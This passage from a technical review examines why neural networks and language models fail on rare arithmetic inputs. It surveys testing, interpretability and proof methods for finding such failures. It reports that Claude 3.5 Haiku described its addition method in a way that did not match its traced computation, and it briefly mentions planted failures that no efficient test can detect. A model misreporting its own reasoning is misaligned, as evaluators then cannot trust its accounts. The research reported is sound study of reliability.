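| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| Tens produce a carry themselves | 252 + 163 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Tens add up to 9, units produce a carry | 246 + 155 | 68% | 77% | 94% |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 75% | 71% | 80% |

The models make their errors where the hypothesis predicts, but they make fewer than it implies. A model that ignored the units could not distinguish the last two types of sum. It would write a carry equally often in both, so its accuracies on the two types would add up to 100%, however often it wrote one. The three models' accuracies add up to between 143% and 174%, so all three must be using some information from the units column.

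Baeumel and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the digits of the answer from a model's internal values while it wrote the hundreds digit. In Mistral and the larger Gemma model, probes for the units digit stayed below 24% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing. The models thus seem to represent the units digit weakly at that point, which is compatible with their making partial use of it.

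The overall accuracy figures need a similar correction. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that one-digit lookahead with random guessing should get 97.4% of hundreds digits right, and describe this as an upper bound. Their calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely:

$$\frac{18\times 1+1\times 0.5}{19}=0.974.$$

But two random digits add up to 9 a tenth of the time, not a nineteenth, so the prediction should be about 95%. With no worked example in the prompt, Gemma-2-2B scored 92.2%, Mistral scored 94.0% and Gemma-2-9B scored 98.8%. Gemma-2-9B's score is above both the corrected prediction and the original one.

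A few hundred random questions would reveal this gap, so an average would not hide it. These tests do not measure the much rarer chains that pass through many columns.

### Why more numbers make it worse

Adding more numbers creates larger carries, so the digits in the next column are less often enough to determine that column's own carry. With k numbers, the largest possible carry is 9k/10 rounded down, which is 3 when k is 4. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28, so the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3, depending on the units. The units add up to 21 and carry 2, which raises the tens to 30, so the correct carry is 3.

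With four numbers, the next column is inconclusive whenever its sum ends in 7, 8 or 9. Baeumel and colleagues predict 87.8% accuracy on the hundreds digit in this case, falling to 55.5% with ten numbers. Accuracy on whole answers fell much faster. In the first version of the study, from February 2025, Baeumel and colleagues gave each model 5,000 questions for each number of operands:

| Numbers added | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | Llama-3-8B |
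|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93.4% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 64.9% | 66.4% | 95.5% |
| 4 | 41.7% | 37.6% | 59.5% |
| 5 | 20.4% | 15.1% | 25.9% |

Limited lookahead can explain only part of this decline. The predicted decline depends on the model guessing at random when the next column doesn't determine the carry. With four random numbers, some carries from the units are much more likely than others. A model that always chose the more likely result would get about 95% of hundreds digits right while looking ahead only to the tens, almost the same as for two numbers.

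The models also made errors on the units digit, which needs no carry. With four numbers, Mistral got only 64% of units digits right and Gemma 58%. Some of these errors may result from a wrong digit further left, but the models probably also had trouble adding several digits in one step. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that the poor results on eight or more numbers are partly due to training data with few long sums.

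### Larger models and longer tokens

Llama-3 writes up to three digits as a single token. The 8-billion-weight version answered at least 99% of each type of three-digit sum correctly, including those where the tens digits add up to 9, since it produces the whole answer at once. Baeumel and colleagues therefore gave it six-digit sums, which take two tokens. Accuracy on the thousands digit, the last digit of the first token, dropped sharply when a carry had to start in the tens and pass through the hundreds to reach it.

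The larger, 70-billion-parameter version had the same weakness. It wrote that digit correctly in 79% of sums with no carry, 67% of sums where the hundreds produced a carry directly, and 48% of sums where the carry came from the tens. It also had other difficulties, since it got about a fifth of these digits wrong even with no carry. The percentages are rough because there were only 100 questions of each type.

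### How the models add internally

An experiment on Gemma-2-9B provides more direct evidence that models use the next column. Baeumel and colleagues ran the model on sums with no carry, such as 347 + 231, but replaced the values of the neurons that handle the tens with their values from a sum whose tens do carry, such as 347 + 482. Across 200 such cases, the probability of the original hundreds digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and that of the digit one higher rose by 48.8. These neurons therefore help pass on the carry. The change was only about half that of a complete switch, so other parts of the model may also contribute.

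*All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit for mental arithmetic that gathers information from earlier tokens and computes the answer at the last token. The circuit transfers between models, so different models may also share weaknesses.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds two-digit numbers in a less familiar way. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how it computes 36 + 59. One path estimates that the answer is near 92, and another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to find that it ends in 5. Together they give 95, without a separate step for the carry.

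This method works if the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, because then only one nearby number has the right last digit. For a long sum, the estimate would have to be extremely precise. For example, 4444444444 + 5555555555 and 4444444444 + 5555555556 differ by one part in ten billion, but the first answer has ten digits and the second has eleven. Lindsey and colleagues did not test such sums, and a model may use another method for them.

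General training seems to make the arithmetic reusable. The component that responds to a 6 and a 9 is also active when the model predicts times in astronomical tables and years in journal citations. When the researchers replaced it with the component for two 9s, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Practice in one setting can therefore help in others, but an error in the shared component could also affect them all.

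Asked how it got 95, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as schools teach. That account doesn't match the computation that the researchers found. An evaluator therefore cannot learn which cases a model might miss just by asking it to explain its method. (Lindsey and colleagues caution that their own tracing gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try.)

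### What reasoning and calculators fix

Nearly all these tests require an immediate answer, but in ordinary use a model can write out its steps first. Writing out the steps helped small transformers with parity and multiplication, and it would probably help large ones similarly.

However, the steps have to be small enough. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (October 2026) trained a six-layer model with about 10.6 million weights to multiply by writing out the steps. The model got the single-digit products and their zeros right and added two numbers almost perfectly. But the format required it to add as many as nine numbers in one step, and it scored 0% on multi-digit products. The natural remedy would be to split that step into additions of two numbers.

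Reasoning did not always prevent errors in GPT-5.2 either. On January 22, 2026, Sato tried the parentheses problem on GPT-5.2-Thinking, the version that reasons before answering, through its web interface. The model often called an unbalanced string balanced. Sato does not report the number of attempts, so the error rate is unknown.

A calculator can remove arithmetic errors altogether if the model uses it correctly every time. Sato notes that the horizon for multiplication could then be infinite. But the model must decide to call the calculator, enter the right numbers and use the result properly. Let c be the share of calculations that it sends to the tool, e the error rate on those it does unaided, and t the error rate in using the tool. The overall error rate is

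$$(1-c)\,e+c\,t.$$

Sato points out that a model may multiply small numbers itself, or skip a calculator call to save time and space in a long chain of reasoning. Errors on calculations that look easy could therefore remain. A calculator also cannot correct errors in planning. *Learning to Use Tools* (August 2026) studied puzzles in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Without tools, calculation errors were frequent, but planning errors became much more common when the puzzles had four numbers instead of three.

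A model can have such gaps and still do advanced work. Sato observes that GPT-5.2 can write complex code for simulating fluids, and language models went on to do research-level mathematics in 2026. Written reasoning and computer-checked proofs can catch errors that would make an immediate answer wrong. But success on hard problems is poor evidence of reliability on easy ones. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), which tests vision rather than arithmetic, GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while people averaged 96.1%.

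The arithmetic results above come from models released no later than December 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 are newer and much stronger, and may not fail on the same inputs. A failure on 127 × 82 is easy to check and correct, but correcting it would not show whether the model gets every other product right.

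## Finding wrong inputs by testing behaviour

Anyone with a calculator can check the answer to a multiplication, but many tasks have no such check. Software testers call a means of deciding whether an output is right a *test oracle*. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the right output for a large language model may be unknown, ambiguous or too expensive to obtain. Without an oracle, an evaluator cannot score a random test or measure a zero-error horizon.

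The evaluator can still check whether a network's answers to related questions contradict each other, or whether its answers contradict those of another network or a simple model of its behaviour. These methods don't require the right answer for every test input. But most of them find a rare failure only if the tests include one of the rare inputs that cause it.

### Relations between answers

Metamorphic testing checks whether a program's answers to related inputs are consistent with each other. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced it with examples such as a program that finds the shortest route between two points of a graph. In a large graph, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from x to y equals the shortest distance from y to x. If the program gives two different distances, at least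 one is wrong.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a relation as an implication. For two inputs it is

$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1,x_2)\Rightarrow \mathcal{R}_o(f(x_1),f(x_2)),$$

which means that whenever the inputs are related in one stated way, the outputs must be related in another.

For addition, moving an amount t from one number to the other leaves the total unchanged:

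$$f(a,b)=f(a-t,\;b+t).$$

The sums 99999 + 1 and 50000 + 50000 are equal, so a network must give the same answer to both. Only the first has a carry chain. The two-column procedure that Quirke and Barez found in their small network gives 99000 for the first sum and 100000 for the second. An evaluator who sees both answers can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the correct total.

The relation lets the evaluator test the algorithm without knowing the correct answer, but the tests still have to include the rare input. A metamorphic test runs two sums instead of one, which at most doubles the chance of including a rare carry if the amount moved is also random. The evaluator would still need more than three billion tests for a 95% chance of including a carry through every column of a ten-digit sum.

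Even a hard sum may not produce a contradiction. Suppose the evaluator starts from 99999 + 1 and moves a random amount from the first number to the second. In nine-tenths of the ways to split 100,000 into two positive whole numbers, neither number ends in zero, so the carry again starts in the units and passes through the other four columns. The two-column procedure answers 99000 to all of these sums, so its wrong answers agree. Splitting the total into 50000 + 50000 would reveal a contradiction because that sum has no chain of carries, but the evaluator needs some reason to choose it.

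Chen and colleagues recommended choosing inputs deliberately in this way. They assumed that the program contained an error even if its first answer looked plausible, and built the second input to expose a particular type of mistake. For example, swapping two equations in a linear system leaves the solution unchanged, but it may make the program start its elimination from a different equation. The swap can therefore expose an error in how the program chooses where to start. Testers need to know the subject well enough to guess where programs go wrong.

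Some relations cannot expose a carrying error. Swapping the two numbers does not change the sum of any column, so the two-column procedure always gives the same answer for a + b and b + a. A network that answered 0 to every question would also satisfy both relations.

Swapping the two numbers in a sum exposes errors in large language models. *Do PhD-level LLMs Truly Grasp Elementary Addition?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,700 cases in which a model gave different answers to A + B and B + A. The published version, *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, covers 12 models and numbers up to 2⁶⁴, and reports high accuracy on ordinary sums.

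Metamorphic testing is most useful where nobody knows the right answer. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) found that a chess engine gave opposite valuations to equivalent boards, and that GPT-4 forecast sports records that moved in both directions over time, although a record can only improve. *LGMT* (2026) takes its relations from logic. "If P then Q" is equivalent to "if not Q then not P", so a model that accepts an argument in one form and rejects it in the other has made an error. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that once a relation is written down, testers can use it to check millions of generated inputs.

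Relations about language are less exact than relations about numbers, because rewording a sentence can change its meaning. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, using 36 relations. On average, 18% of the tests found a violation. The researchers checked 937 violations by hand, and only about 60% were real errors. The method also found failures that a comparison with labelled answers had missed, 11% by their count.

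### Correcting a network with its own answers

For some functions, an evaluator can get the right answer on a rare input without relying on the network's output for that input. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed in 1993 how to turn a program that is right on most inputs into one that is right on every input with high probability. Their method, *self-correction*, runs the program on random inputs and computes the answer for the original input from the results.

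Parity is the simplest case. Write x ⊕ r for the string that has a 1 wherever x and r differ. If f is parity, then f(x ⊕ r) = f(x) ⊕ f(r). To find the parity of x, the evaluator draws a random string r, runs the network on r and on x ⊕ r, and calculates

$$f(x\oplus r)\oplus f(r).$$

If x = 00000001 and r = 01101001, then x ⊕ r = 01101000. The string r has four 1s, so its parity is 0, and x ⊕ r has three, so its parity is 1. The XOR of the two parities is 0 ⊕ 1 = 1, which is the parity of x.

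This works because x ⊕ r is just as random as r, whatever x is. If the network is wrong on a share ε of all strings, each of the two runs has probability ε of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most 2ε, as O'Donnell (2012) explains in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*. If the network is wrong on 1% of strings, this method has at most a 2% chance of being wrong on any x, including a string that the network always gets wrong when run on it directly.

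The evaluator can then repeat the calculation with new random strings and take a majority vote. The chance of error is at most 0.12% with three rounds, about 1 in 13,000 with five, and about 1 in 37 million with eleven.

Suppose a parity network is right on all 100-bit strings except those with 20 or fewer 1s, which make up about 1 in 1.8 billion. Random tests are unlikely to find strings this rare. If a user supplies a string with ten 1s, the network's direct answer is wrong. But self-correction gives the network only random strings, which are rarely ones it gets wrong, so a single round fails at most about once in 900 million attempts.

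If the direct answer differs from the corrected one, the evaluator has probably found an input on which the network fails. An operator can run this check on every user input, so nobody has to guess the rare class beforehand.

Self-correction requires a low average error on random inputs, and a related test can establish this without any known right answers. The evaluator draws random strings x and y and checks whether f(x) ⊕ f(y) = f(x ⊕ y). O'Donnell shows that if this holds with probability at least 1 − ε, the network agrees with some parity function on at least a fraction 1 − ε of all strings. If about 300 random checks all pass, the evaluator can be 95% confident that ε is at most 1%.

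"Some parity function" here means the parity of some subset of the bits, so a network that ignored the last bit or always answered 0 would pass every check. The evaluator has to rule out such networks. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes a second test for similar functions, which makes the smallest possible change to a random input and checks that the answer changes as it should. For parity, the evaluator would flip each bit in turn and check that the answer changes every time. But this requires already knowing that every flip must change the answer, which is most of the rule.

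Warmbrand also describes self-correction for multiplication. The evaluator splits each number into two random parts and combines four products:

$$xy=x_1y_1+x_1y_2+x_2y_1+x_2y_2,$$

with simple adjustments when the random parts add up to more than the largest number allowed. If the network is wrong on at most one product in 16, all four are right with probability at least 3/4, and a majority vote does the rest. Warmbrand's formula gives 166 rounds, or 664 products, for a one-in-a-million chance of error.

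In principle, the corrector would have repaired the Neural GPU that multiplied random 100-digit numbers with less than 1% error but failed on 2 × 2 padded with zeros. It would have replaced each padded 2 with random 100-digit numbers, and each round would have given the right answer at least 96% of the time. The same approach is of little use for addition, because replacing the numbers with random ones requires a program that can already add.

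Self-correction needs a known rule for rebuilding f(x) from the function's values at random points, and there is no obvious rule like this for the long Collatz step. The error rate must also be low on uniformly random inputs. A parity network trained on strings where only a tenth of the bits are 1s could be very accurate on such strings but useless on the uniformly random ones the corrector sends it. For parity, the argument also requires an average error below 25%, so it does not apply to a transformer that never learned parity.

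Researchers have begun to automate the search for such rules. The system in *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2024) runs a program on related random inputs and fits equations to the outputs. In the version published in 2026, the system found rules for 43 of 80 mathematical functions using a fixed set of ways to relate the inputs, and for 64 when Claude Opus 4.1 proposed new ways.

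The researchers knew the formula for each function, so they could check the rules by algebra. With the fixed set, the best fitting method produced 87 rules that passed and 46 that failed. An evaluator who has only a network's outputs can't do this, and may accept an equation that fits the sample but is false. The system may also miss a rule that exists.

### Extracting a simpler machine

Some networks behave like a *finite automaton*, a machine simple enough for a person to read. It has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads a string, one symbol at a time. It accepts or rejects the string according to the state it ends in. Parity needs only two states, one for an even number of 1s so far and one for an odd number.

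Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, build such a machine from a trained recurrent network in a loop:

1. A learning algorithm called L* runs the network on chosen strings and builds the smallest automaton that fits the results.
2. A search looks for a string that the automaton and the network classify differently.
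3. If the search finds one, L* uses this counterexample to improve the automaton, and the search starts again.
4. The loop ends when the search finds no more differences or time runs out.

Testing random strings would be a slow way to find disagreements once the L* automaton and the network nearly agree. Weiss and colleagues therefore use the network's internal states to choose strings. They group similar states to build a second, rougher automaton, then look for strings on which the two automata disagree. They run the network on each such string, and its output determines which automaton is wrong. If the L* automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample. If the rougher one is wrong, they split one of its groups and continue searching.

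One network trained to recognise balanced parentheses scattered among letters correctly classified all of its roughly 44,700 training strings and at least 99.9% of a separate set. Random search found two counterexamples in 400 seconds, and the resulting automaton handled parentheses nested only two deep. The guided search found ten, and its automaton handled nesting up to eight deep. The ninth of these counterexamples was an unbalanced string that the network accepted.

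Three other networks had perfect accuracy on their training strings and on 2,000 test strings, yet the search quickly found strings that they wrongly accepted:

| Task | Training strings | Counterexamples found | Network errors among them | Search time for the first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | 40,000 | 7 | 3 | 1.6 seconds |
| Digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters between | 20,000 | 14 | 5 | 85 seconds |
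| Simple lists in a data format | 20,000 | 13 | 8 | 7.1 seconds |

A network trained to recognise email addresses accepted 25.net, which has no @ sign. Random search found no errors in that network in 400 seconds. Another network, trained to recognise strings containing the digits 1 to 5 in order, accepted aca11, which has no 2, 3, 4 or 5.

These results are consistent with the perfect test scores. Passing 2,000 random tests limits the error rate to about 0.15%, and only for strings from the same source. Half the test strings were valid, and the researchers made the invalid email addresses by slightly altering valid ones, so short invalid strings such as 25.net could be very rare in the test.

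A counterexample shows that the automaton and the network disagree, but the network is often right. It had correctly classified 18 of the 34 counterexamples in the table. Someone still has to judge each string, for example by recognising that 25.net is not an email address, but this is much easier than writing a complete rule.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, propose checking a network against an automaton extracted from it when nobody knows the true rule. This comparison can show where the network departs from its own usual behaviour, but it will miss any error that the automaton has copied.

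An unexpectedly large automaton can be a clue that a network has learned the wrong rule, even if the evaluator doesn't know the right one. Weiss and colleagues extracted the exact rule from all seven networks trained on a standard set of small languages, each in under two seconds. But for the network trained on simple lists, the extraction produced an automaton with 441 states before time ran out. A machine that adds binary numbers from the right needs to remember only whether it is carrying a 1. One that drops a carry after 20 columns must also track how far the carry has travelled, which takes about 20 more states.

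This approach works best on simple rules. Wang and colleagues note that extraction from outputs alone becomes extremely slow when a network does complicated processing. The guided search of Weiss and colleagues relies on a recurrent network's running state, which a standard transformer lacks. Even when the loop ends by itself, the automaton and the network may still differ on a string the search missed.

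### Comparing separately trained models

Training a second network on the same task gives the evaluator another set of answers. Where the two networks disagree, at least one is wrong. Let u be the share of inputs on which at least one network is wrong, and s the share on which both give the same wrong answer. The rate of disagreement is then

$$d=u-s.$$

The evaluator can measure d but not s. Two networks that fail on the same inputs in the same way never disagree, no matter how often they are wrong.

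Comparing networks therefore finds failures that vary with the seed, such as the padded products on which different Neural GPUs failed, but misses failures that all the networks share. For example, any two networks that follow the two-column procedure will both give 99000 as the answer to 99999 + 1. Comparing the eleven Collatz networks that appeared to use only the last four binary digits would probably reveal few of the errors this limit causes. Warmbrand similarly warns that in ordinary software, a second program written as a check is likely to contain the same common mistake as the first.

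Networks of different designs may share fewer errors. On the flip-flop task, the recurrent networks made no errors where many transformers did, so whenever the two designs disagreed, the transformer would have been wrong. But an evaluator would not know this in advance and would need another way to decide which network was right.

Comparing two networks has the same problem with rare inputs as metamorphic testing. If one network can carry across at most six columns and another across at most thirty, they give different answers on every sum with a carry across ten columns, but random sums hardly ever contain one.

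### Searching for hard inputs

A guided search starts from an ordinary input, makes small changes, and keeps those that raise a score. The score might be the network's uncertainty about its answer, or the difference between the probabilities two networks assign to the same answer. The search helps if the score rises gradually as the input gets closer to one the network gets wrong.

Suppose that a network adding ten-digit numbers becomes slightly less certain with each further column that a carry from the units passes through. The search replaces one random digit at a time. A replacement extends the carry by a column if it changes one of the two digits in the next column (probability 1/10) to the one value that makes that column add up to 9 (also 1/10). Each further column therefore takes about 100 attempts, and a carry through all nine takes about 900. Random sampling would need about 2.2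 billion sums on average to produce such a carry.

If a network's procedure looks back a fixed number of columns, the network's certainty cannot guide the search towards carry chains longer than that. With the two-column procedure, extending the carry chain beyond the columns it reads does not change the calculation of the leading digit. The network's certainty therefore stays the same, and the search does no better than chance at lengthening the chain.

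Testers can also search for inputs that produce new internal behaviour in the network. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes this as coverage-guided testing. Testers choose a measure of how much of the network's behaviour a set of inputs has exercised, then generate inputs to increase it. High coverage suggests a lower chance of undetected errors.

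Coverage can also miss a distinction that the network fails to make. In both 435 + 555 and 445 + 555, the hundreds add up to 9 and the tens do not produce a carry by themselves, so the two-column procedure writes 0 for the thousands digit. This is right for the first sum (990) and wrong for the second (1000). A test that includes only the first sum covers this combination but finds no error.

Weiss and colleagues' experiments show that a search guided by internal states can do far better than random sampling. Their search also explicitly targeted disagreements with the current automaton.

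After finding one failing input, the evaluator still has to work out which others fail. Error-slice discovery methods look for whole groups of failing inputs, but they need the right answers to calculate the loss, and they can find a group only if the sample contains some of its members. Much of the recent automation covers other parts of the task. Erata and colleagues' system proposes relations, and Cho and colleagues' software applies known relations to many inputs.

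### What each method needs and misses

| Method | What the evaluator must know | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Metamorphic testing | A relation that right answers must satisfy | Wrong answers that satisfy the relation, and rare inputs that no test includes |
| Self-testing | The function's algebraic structure, and enough to exclude other functions that share it | Failures on a rare class, since it measures only average error |
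| Self-correction | How to rebuild an answer from answers to random inputs, and that the network is usually right on those | Failures that are common among random inputs |
| Automaton extraction | Enough about the task to judge a string or an automaton | Differences that the search does not reach, especially when the network's behaviour is complicated |
| Comparing models | How to train or obtain another model for the task | Errors that all the models share, and rare inputs that no test includes |
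| Guided search | A score that rises as inputs approach a failure, and a way to recognise the failure | Failures that cause no gradual change in the score |

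## Finding wrong inputs by reading the network, and proving there are none

Behavioural tests find a rare failure only if they include an input that causes it. A researcher who can read the learned algorithm from the network's weights might work out which inputs it gets wrong without running them, or even prove that there are none. Researchers have done both, but only on small networks and by relying heavily on what they already knew about the task.

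### Did analysis predict the failure on long carries?

Quirke and Barez write that analysis predicted a rare case with high loss in their one-layer adder and that experiment confirmed it. Much of the prediction came from the rules of addition. To guide their work, they listed what any correct method must do, including passing a carry through several columns that each add up to 9. They noted that this calculation must run right to left, whereas the network writes its answer left to right. They also made long chains of these carries more common in training and wrote test questions such as 81818 + 18182 to cover them.

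In their paper, they first show the high loss on long chains in training curves sorted by the type of calculation each question needs. They explain what each attention head does only afterwards.

Reading the network revealed the two-column limit, which fits the measured error rate. Someone who knew only the rules of addition could have guessed that long chains would be hard, but not where the network would start to fail.

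An evaluator who did not know the rules could still have discovered that most of the network's answer digits depend on only three pairs of digits. This is a flaw only if the correct answer digits depend on more pairs. To see that they do, the evaluator would need at least one known sum in which a distant digit changes the answer.

### A failure deduced from a circuit

In a better example, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense networks with a similar training loss.

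In one task, the network must close a flat list with one bracket or a nested list with two. The right answer depends on how many brackets are still open, but the network uses an average. One component detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages this signal over all the text so far. Another head calls for two closing brackets if the average is high enough. With b opening brackets among n tokens, the signal is proportional to

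$$\frac{b}{n}.$$

A nested list with two opening brackets in 20 tokens therefore gives the same signal as a flat list with one in 10, so the network should fail on long nested lists. Gao and colleagues found that it did. Dense networks of similar ability failed in the same way, so studying a readable network can suggest tests for networks that nobody can read.

The rule for closing brackets gives no reason to expect a list's length to matter, so finding this failure depended on reading the circuit far more than finding the adder's did. The researchers still needed to know the rule to recognise the answers as wrong. They chose this circuit and two others for their apparent simplicity, and spent about a day on each. Keeping such networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

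Zero weights need no explanation, but most nonzero weights remain unexplained even in these networks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to describe the inputs on which a single weight matters, then tests the description by removing the weight. This worked for 15% of the nonzero weights in one sparse model and 9.6% in another, but only 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models.

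### How the accurate adders carry

The most detailed circuit analysis of addition covers the 46 small networks trained by Quirke and colleagues. The accurate ones use a carry with three possible values: yes, no and uncertain. The carry is uncertain when a column's digits add up to 9, because it then depends on whether the column to the right carries.

To combine the value t of one column with the value u of the columns to its right, the network keeps t unless it is uncertain:

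$$t\circ u=\begin{cases}t & \text{if } t \text{ is yes or no},\\ u & \text{if } t \text{ is uncertain}.\end{cases}$$

The units column receives no carry, so a sum of 9 there counts as a no. The table shows the working for 36748 + 23254 = 60002.

| Column | Sum of its digits | Carry out, from this column alone | Carry out, after combining | Carry in | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten thousands | 5 | no | no | 1 | 6 |
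| Thousands | 9 | uncertain | yes | 1 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 9 | uncertain | yes | 1 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | uncertain | yes | 1 | 0 |
| Units | 12 | yes | yes | 0 | 2 |

The one-layer network's two-column procedure would give 59002.

The grouping of the values does not affect the result, so a network can start combining them before it has read the whole question. Quirke and colleagues traced the order in which one five-digit network does this. The network classifies the hundreds column when it reads the second number's hundreds digit, and then classifies the tens. It determines the carry out of the tens when it reads the units, and completes the chain at the equals sign, in time to write the leading digit. The researchers reached this account after testing and rejecting two others.

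They confirmed the role of the carry in four networks by swapping in internal values from sums with a different carry, which changed the answer as the algorithm implies. The component that applies the carry behaves like a switch. Its output changed abruptly as they gradually moved its input from "no carry" to "carry".

### What the map leaves out

If the map of a circuit is complete, the network should still work when researchers disable every component not on the map. Quirke and colleagues found that a five-digit addition network still worked with only its mapped components.

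The map was incomplete for networks that both add and subtract. With only the mapped components active, these networks still chose the right operation and sign but got some subtraction digits wrong. The map had missed several attention heads that pass on the borrow. In the six-digit network, three heads share this job, so disabling any one of them has almost no effect, and the original search had tested components one at a time. When the researchers swapped the output of all three heads together, the answer digit changed every time. Restoring about ten missing components brought subtraction accuracy back to at least 94%, whereas restoring the same number of randomly chosen components barely helped.

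Researchers can miss a component because it is redundant or because it rarely matters. If disabling a component changes the answer only on inputs that occur with probability p, average accuracy falls by at most p. For example, a component that matters only when a carry crosses every column of a ten-digit sum would look useless in a test on a million random sums. Averaging can therefore hide the causes of rare failures as well as the failures themselves.

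Finding the right algorithm in a network also does not show that the network always follows it. Quirke and colleagues found the same basic circuit in every accurate network, but their 12-digit addition network still made three errors in a million questions. An exact algorithm would make none, so the errors must come from something outside the circuit or from some imprecision within it.

The internal evidence is also weakest for long numbers, where random tests are least informative. The four networks tested in most detail handled six or eight digits. In networks for longer numbers, the internal values for "carry" and "no carry" are closer together, which makes it hard to trace where the network computes the carry.

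Liu and colleagues note that learned algorithms generally do not match the "ideal" or "minimal" ones that a theorist would construct. On a simplified flip-flop task that needs only one attention head, one of their trained networks had 48 heads, including one with exactly the ideal pattern. Attention that was easy to read did not prevent errors.

Some failures may also be deliberate. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains a network can plant some kinds of failure that no efficient test can find.

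### From "verified" to calibrated confidence

Quirke and colleagues have become more cautious in their claims about their networks. In the 2024 version, they say that they "fully verify" an addition network, and they call the best networks "known-good". For that label, researchers had to understand the network's algorithm and circuits and to have identified and tested every possible edge case, and the network could make at most one error in a million questions.

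A footnote explains that "verified" means experiments support the circuit's role in producing the answer, not that there is a mathematical proof. The accuracy condition also needed about three million questions without an error, but the researchers tested one million.

The 2026 version aims to identify the algorithm "with calibrated confidence". It rates the evidence from most techniques as medium or medium-high, and only the search for the basic circuit as high. It also reports the missing subtraction components and does not claim that the findings apply to large language models. This describes the evidence more fairly, since the evidence strongly supports a particular algorithm but does not prove that the networks are always right.

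### Proving a minimum accuracy

A proof has to cover every input, including those nobody thought to test. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ possible lists, about 16.8 million, so the researchers could also measure each network's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. The exact accuracy averaged 99.92% across 151 networks trained from different seeds.

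These networks have one layer and one attention head. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, and copies what it attends to. Understanding this allows a much shorter proof than running the networks on every list.

The output depends on a weighted blend of the numbers in the list. For (10, 63, 20, 5), the right answer is 63. If the network answers 63 whenever the places holding 10 and 20 are both filled with the same number from the list, such as two 10s or two 20s, the mathematics of the blend guarantees that it also answers 63 for the original list. The proof therefore checks only lists with at most three different numbers. The order of the numbers hardly matters, so the proof can assume the worst order with little loss.

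Shorter proofs simplify more of the calculation and assume the worst about whatever they leave out. Suppose that one part of the calculation contributes y and another contributes −y plus or minus 1, where y is 0 or 10. The total is never below −1. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately allows y to be 0 in one and 10 in the other, and gets −11. A researcher who knows that the second part depends mainly on y can move its average into the first part and recover the bound of −1. Using this trick doubled the guaranteed accuracy of one type of proof:

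| Proof | Approximate number of arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Simplify further, with the averaging trick | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Simplify further, without the trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

Among proofs of similar length, the bounds were also tighter for networks that fitted the simple description of attention more closely.

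The 95.3% guarantee is for average accuracy, so it leaves about 790,000 lists on which the network might be wrong, and a rare failure could be among them. But the calculation identifies the lists it has certified, so an evaluator could run the network on the rest. The method also works for other input distributions, so once someone has identified a rare class of inputs, a researcher could try to prove a bound for that class alone.

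The analysis does point to one such class, lists that contain only numbers below about 7. Copying becomes unreliable for these numbers, and roughly one list in 7,000 contains no others. Even if the networks got all of these lists wrong, that would explain less than a fifth of their average error rate.

Later work suggests that a failed proof can be informative. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations of a solid. Earlier researchers claimed to understand these networks but missed much of their structure. The paper's new explanation led to proofs for a large share of the networks, and many of those without a proof did not fit the explanation. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that learn addition that wraps around like the hours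 on a clock, and explains how one layer does its part of the calculation, which earlier accounts had not explained.

### Proof through recursion

Proving that a network has no wrong inputs is much easier if the network is designed to work in small, separate steps. In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song (2017) used a network that issues instructions, such as "write this digit" or "move one column left", which ordinary code carries out. They trained it on 200 worked additions of numbers with up to three digits.

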